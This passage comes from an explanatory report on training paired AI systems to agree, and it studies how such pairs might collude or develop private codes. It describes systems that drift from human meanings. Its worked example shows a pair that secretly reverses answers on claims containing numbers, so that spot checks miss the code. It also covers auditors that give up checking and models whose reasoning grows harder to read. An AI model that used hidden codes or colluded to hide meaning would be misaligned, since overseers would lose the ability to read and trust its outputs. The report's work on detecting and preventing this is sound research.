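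The drawback is that somebody has to observe the outcome, which rules out many of the questions for which output agreement is attractive. Another problem arises if the designer uses the forecasts to choose an action, because only the forecasts about that action can be scored. A proof that a zero-sum contest can still lead to the best action assumes that both systems have the same beliefs about what each action would cause. Without that assumption, a better-informed system could gain by steering the designer toward an action where it has an advantage over its rival. Even with opposed payments, the systems may have a reason to cooperate if training gives them some other aim in common.

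Players can also cooperate when their payments are partly opposed. Aharon and colleagues tested language models on a game in which two players separately decide who should receive each disc on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The models played against recorded human choices and behaved much like a program designed to cooperate. When one player was a model, the pair earned about 61 points together, compared with 51 when both were people. Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff barely changed how much it earned.

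A *solver-auditor* scheme sets the systems against each other by rewarding the solver for producing an answer and the auditor for finding mistakes in it. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) add a program that keeps adjusting both rewards during training. They report that this reduced hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52% in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B.

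The adjustment is necessary because a harsh penalty for the solver can remove the auditor's incentive to check. Suppose the auditor loses 0.1 points for each audit and gains 1 point for each mistake it finds. Auditing then raises its expected score only if more than 10% of the answers are wrong. If a large penalty pushes the solver's error rate below 10%, the auditor does better to stop checking, and the solver can then become careless again.

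The scheme also needs a reliable way to settle disputes. Programmers can often do this by running tests, but there may be no equivalent for an essay or a medical opinion. Training and running an auditor adds to the cost. The 52% result is encouraging evidence that adjusting the rewards can improve answers, but it doesn't show that the two systems would resist collusion, since the analysis assumes they don't collude.

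## Can joint training teach a pair a private code?

Language models can match on an obvious answer without training together. Joint training can give a pair conventions that nobody else would guess, because each system's reward depends on what the other has learned to do. Researchers have mostly studied this with *referential games*. A sender sees two images, one marked as the target, and picks a symbol. A receiver sees the symbol and the same two images in random order, and guesses which is the target. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The symbols start out meaningless, so the reward favours any use of them that helps the receiver.

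### A code that worked on random noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained small neural networks on this game with photographs from 463 categories, such as beavers and bayonets. In a second version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs from the same two categories, which should have pushed them to communicate about beavers in general instead of one picture of a beaver.

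The networks received each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition program. After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these lists with random numbers. The table shows how often the receiver picked the right target; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
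| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The pair succeeded even on noise, which contains no objects to name, so the code must have carried a comparison between the two inputs, such as which scored higher on some measure that both networks had learned to compute. Two lists of random numbers will differ on such a measure just as two photographs do. In a further test on 1,000 pairs of random inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time when the other input became the target.

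The game also requires only a comparison, since the receiver chooses between two images and one bit is enough for that. Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with 100 symbols as with only two, which are too few to name 463 kinds of thing.

The two networks had also come to agree on which images were alike. Their similarity scores correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those of the original image data. The sender scored a cabin in a field and a telephone as almost identical, and two avocados as quite different.

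The information in a code can change with the game. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) describes agents that used 1,068 different messages for 3,000 objects. When the designers changed the agents' viewpoints so that an object's location was less useful, the agents used eight messages, mostly about colour.

### Drifting away from human language

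Those networks started with no language. In later experiments, agents learned from human text before training together for a task reward. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used two translation programs. The first translated a sentence into an intermediate language, and the second translated the result into a third. The first program's reward depended on the final translation, so nothing required the intermediate sentence to remain good prose, and it drifted far from ordinary language.

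Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, define *semantic drift* as using messages in ways that don't fit their original meanings. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measures it separately from *structural drift*, in which the text stops resembling natural language. Readers can easily spot structural drift but may miss semantic drift, because "a dog on the grass" is still a fluent sentence after a pair has started using it for cats. With yes/no answers, semantic drift is the only kind to worry about.

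### Do language models do this?

Current language models start with a far better command of human language than these programs had, so it might be harder for training to pull them away from it. But a reward for final answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning before them. This is also true of Co-RL, which compares only its two models' final answers.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested the effect on single models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school maths problems by rewarding correct final answers or having them imitate worked solutions, with five runs for each method. Then they showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. The Llama and Gemma models trained with rewards produced reasoning that was harder to follow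 than the reasoning of those trained by imitation, even at similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, so its improvement depended little on new ways of reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller also had separate runs of the same model read each other's reasoning. The rewarded Llama and Gemma runs understood one another less well than the imitating runs did, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each rewarded run had drifted in its own direction. That may be right, but the comparison favours the imitating runs because they had all learned to write like the same solutions.

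Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that good performance requires unreadable reasoning. A model that reasoned in plain English and never got an answer wrong would count as infinitely far from human language, because people sometimes get answers wrong. They acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they still consider it language drift.

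Models can also invent codes while working together. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, when prompted to, models in referential games developed ways of writing that outsiders found hard to interpret. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handling a simulated emergency had a limited budget for messages and a chance to review what had gone wrong. Some of them created non-English languages with their own grammar, which new agents could learn. However, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) describes models that succeed in reference games without forming agreements specific to one partner, so success at a shared task is not a sign of a private code.

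*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) cites 2024 research showing that models trained together may send messages that look readable but secretly carry other meanings.

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen models to solve maths problems by debate, then tested them with new partners. Each model answered a question alone, then saw both answers and revised its own twice. Qu and colleagues compared a standard training method with one that prepares each model for an imagined partner, which tries to make the pair fail but is penalised for behaving differently from the real partner. The table gives some of the results. For two trained models, a problem counts as solved only if both give the right answer.

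| Models in the test | Standard training | Training against a worse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-4B | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with an untrained Llama | 58.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B with an untrained Llama | 37.8% | 40.5% |

Standard training evidently left some models too dependent on a particular kind of partner, but such dependence doesn't require a code. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right about 38% of the time with a weak partner and at least 85% with a strong one, so it must have taken many answers from the strong partner. Qu and colleagues attribute such failures partly to *free-riding*, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. They call the debate experiment a proof of concept, and they measured whether answers were right, not whether words had changed their meaning.

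A direct test would be to train two language models to agree with each other and then check whether outsiders still understand their answers. The experiments so far make it plausible that such a pair could develop a private code, but they don't show how likely that is.

### When the answers themselves become the code

Under output agreement, the systems can't read each other's answers, but those answers can still become a code. Suppose the two systems from the 80% example judge whether claims are true, and half of the claims contain a number. During training, both systems learn to reverse their answers whenever a claim contains a number.

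The two systems still match on 68% of claims, because they both reverse their answers on claims with numbers. After subtracting chance agreement, they still score 0.18. But if a reader takes their answers literally, they are right only half the time overall, with 80% right on claims without numbers and 20% on claims with them. When the two systems agree, they are also right half the time, compared with 94% if they didn't reverse any answers.

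Unlike answers based only on a superficial shared feature, these answers contain everything the systems worked out, and a reader who knows the code can recover it. A few spot checks would expose a pair that always swapped "true" and "false", but this pair would appear to be guessing until somebody sorted the checked claims by whether they contained a number.

Like a complete swap, this code yields the same reward as honesty, and a system that adopts it alone loses reward, so two models that start with the ordinary meanings should tend to keep them. A code that yields more reward than honesty is a greater danger. For example, two systems might find it easier to agree on which claims sound like a textbook than on which claims are true. Each step towards using "true" for textbook-sounding claims could then raise their reward.

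### Other-Play and the ten levers

Researchers in *zero-shot coordination* try to train agents that can work with partners they have never met. Agents usually learn by *self-play*, in which they train with copies of themselves and can settle on arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they each earn 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

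In self-play, the agents settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1 and match every time. But another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different lever. If agents from different pairs play together, they match with probability 1/9, so their average reward is about 0.11.

*Other-Play* changes the training by giving each player its own random relabelling of whatever is interchangeable in the game. Lever 3 for one player might be lever 7 for the other. A player that always picks "lever 3" now matches only a ninth of the time even during training, while the 0.9 lever is still recognisable to both. Choosing it earns 0.9 with any partner that trained in the same way. In symbols, training looks for the pair of strategies $\pi^1, \pi^2$ that maximises

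$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\phi$ is a random relabelling.

Hu and colleagues then applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and spend hints about colour or rank to help each other play cards in the right order. The five colours are interchangeable, so each player saw them under random labels during training. The table shows the average scores, including those of agents that also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

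| Training | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents almost reached the maximum score with their training partners but were nearly useless with agents they hadn't trained with. One agent might hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and an unfamiliar partner would take it to mean "play your second card".

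Other-Play didn't remove every secret convention. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change this rule, because the rule treats all colours alike.

### Off-belief learning

The same research group later proposed a method that doesn't need a list of what is interchangeable. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, explain it with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns them 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

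Self-play agents use the light, but some pairs settle on "on means cat" and others on "on means dog", so players from different pairs earn 10 together about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. In off-belief learning, each agent assumes that its partner's past actions came from a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, but that future actions will come from the policy it is now learning. Bob can learn nothing about the animal from a light switched at random, but he can see the animal once the barrier is gone, no matter who removed it or why. Alice therefore learns to remove the barrier, and the pair earns 5 with any partner trained this way.

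In Hanabi, agents trained like this scored about 20.9 with both familiar and separately trained partners. Hu and colleagues then repeated the process, using each trained policy as the fixed policy for the next round. The fourth level scored 24.1 with familiar partners and 23.8 with separately trained ones. Other-Play scored 24.1 and 21.8. When paired with a program that imitated human players, the fourth level scored 16.8 and Other-Play scored 8.6.

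Off-belief learning doesn't directly help with output agreement. When two players each act once and simultaneously, there are no past actions to interpret, so the method becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues note that a designer can get around this by treating the players as if they moved in turn, with the second unable to see the first player's move. The second player then learns to match the fixed policy. There is nothing to match if that policy is random, and if it is the original language model, the method amounts to training with a frozen partner.

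### Which remedies suit an agreement payment?

A designer could relabel yes/no questions by tossing a separate coin for each system to decide whether to ask it if a claim is true or if it is false. The designer would then translate the answers back. The table shows how often the two systems would match, assuming the wording doesn't affect their accuracy and both can recognise a widely repeated claim.

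| What both systems do | Same wording | Random wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 0.50 |
| Reverse their answers if the claim contains a number | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Treat every claim as true | 1 | 1 |
| Treat a claim as true if it is widely repeated | 1 | 1 |

Relabelling makes always answering "yes" earn a lower reward than honesty, even under plain output agreement. But it works only when the choices are interchangeable, and "true" and "false" are not. A system that reads the question can still treat every claim as true by answering "yes" when asked if the claim is true and "no" when asked if it is false.

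Relabelling can also leave players with too little information to coordinate. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, none would stand out, and separately trained players would match only a tenth of the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this by letting agents see what their partner is attending to, but output agreement is supposed to keep the systems from observing each other.

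Testing with unseen partners, or *cross-play*, can catch codes that relabelling misses. If a system that reverses its answers for claims with numbers is paired with an honest one from another training run, they match on only 50% of claims instead of 68%. This test needs no trusted answers and seems fairly robust to programming details. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the software and compared the 11 versions whose agents played well enough with their training partners. Those agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, although this was in only one game.

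A designer should choose partners carefully, though. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested in 2020 averaged about 21 points in Hanabi with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training. Across games with 20 members of a board game club, it averaged 9.15, while the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75. Language models trained from the same starting model may similarly pass a test when paired with each other but fail when paired with people.

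Hu and colleagues tried training with a changing population of partners in Hanabi in 2020, without success. They later realised that a population can settle on one arbitrary lever just as a pair can. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by keeping one partner and varying the environment. Their agents cooperated better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. Jacob and colleagues prove that training on many tasks eliminates semantic drift in one family of signalling games, and it also reduced drift in a more complex strategy game. Agreement training may not get the same benefit, because its thousands of questions all involve the same task of matching a partner.

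Anchoring the systems to human language is the most direct defence against drift. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that training with a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift, because the listener keeps the meanings it learned from its original data. A frozen partner would do the same in an agreement scheme, but its labels would never improve. A penalty for departing from the original model's language reduced both kinds of drift in the 2020 experiments, but it protects less when the answers are single words. "True" and "false" are both ordinary words, so a pair could swap them on claims the original model was unsure about and incur almost no penalty.

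*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) anchors a model to people's behaviour instead of their text. Its speaker is rewarded by a listener model that imitates where people look as they hear a description. This could keep the speaker's words understandable to people, but it requires data on human listeners and a task in which people's behaviour shows whether they understood.

A shared falsehood can get past all these defences if it is distinctive enough. Suppose the ten levers are ten answers to a hard question. Nine of them, including the right one, are unfamiliar to both systems, and the tenth is a famous mistake. The systems match about 11% of the time if they pick among the unfamiliar answers, but always match if they both pick the mistake. Relabelling the unfamiliar answers therefore makes the mistake the best choice, just as relabelling the other levers makes the 0.9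 lever the best choice. A separately trained partner will probably have learned the same mistake, and so will one anchored to human text, because people have written the mistake down so often.
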